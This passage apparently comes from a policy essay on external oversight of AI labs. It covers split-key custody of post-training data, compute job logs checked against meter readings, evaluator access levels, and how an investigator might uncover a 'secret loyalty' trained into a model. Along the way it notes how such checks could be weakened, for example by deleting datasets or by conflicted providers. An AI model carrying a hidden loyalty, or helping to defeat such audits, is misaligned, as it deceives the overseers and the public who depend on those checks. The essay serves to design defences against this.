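| Post-training data | An encrypted copy outside the lab, under a split key | It is small, and the lab could otherwise destroy it |
| Weights and pre-training data | Committed, with inspection inside the lab | They are too large and too valuable to copy |

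The log would still reveal cluster sizes and probably the timing of model releases. If a lab could not accept that, it could send the job times and machine names in a separate feed to its compute provider, which would compare them with the meter readings and report only mismatches. This arrangement would be weaker if the provider had invested in the lab.

### The argument over deeper access

Labs and evaluators already disagree about how much outsiders should see. In 2025, two outside evaluators had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with more access would overlook fewer dangerous abilities, exaggerate fewer, and give governments and the public better grounds for trust. They describe three levels of access, from questioning a model with little background information to examining its internals with full information about how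 the company built it. Finding a secret loyalty probably requires close to the highest level, since an investigator needs the training data.

Labs object that evaluators might leak or steal secrets. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries already manage this risk with on-site reading rooms, escorts, temporary accounts, non-disclosure agreements and records of which files each visitor opened. They would also limit evaluators to the information their task requires. These measures should work well against carelessness but less well against a spy on the evaluator's staff, which is a good reason to keep weights and security details out of the custodian's copy.

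Supervising visitors also takes time from staff who may have no experience of it. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one staff member to coordinate and setting common standards, so that each visit does not need a new negotiation. Staff time is a weaker objection to a job log, since an automatic feed needs little attention once it works.

They also point out that companies often volunteer for outside assessments, so the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks. This is weak evidence that the same holds for deeper access, because companies have mostly volunteered for assessments with shallow access.

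Labs also want to watch what evaluators do, to make sure they stay within the agreed limits. Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators have secrets too, such as test questions that a company could train its model to answer. Each side needs something the other wants to hide, which they call a mutual privacy problem. Evaluators might do better work if the company knew their methods. After an early audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped more if it had known the auditors' approach. Bucknall and colleagues respond that the company could get much of the same benefit by giving evaluators more information about the model. They also suggest a neutral intermediary that sees both sides and tells each only what it needs to know.

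A custodian investigating a chief executive has even more reason for secrecy, because a request for the overnight dataset could prompt someone to delete it. The custodian should be able to identify job 481207 from its own copy of the log before anyone at the lab learns about the investigation.
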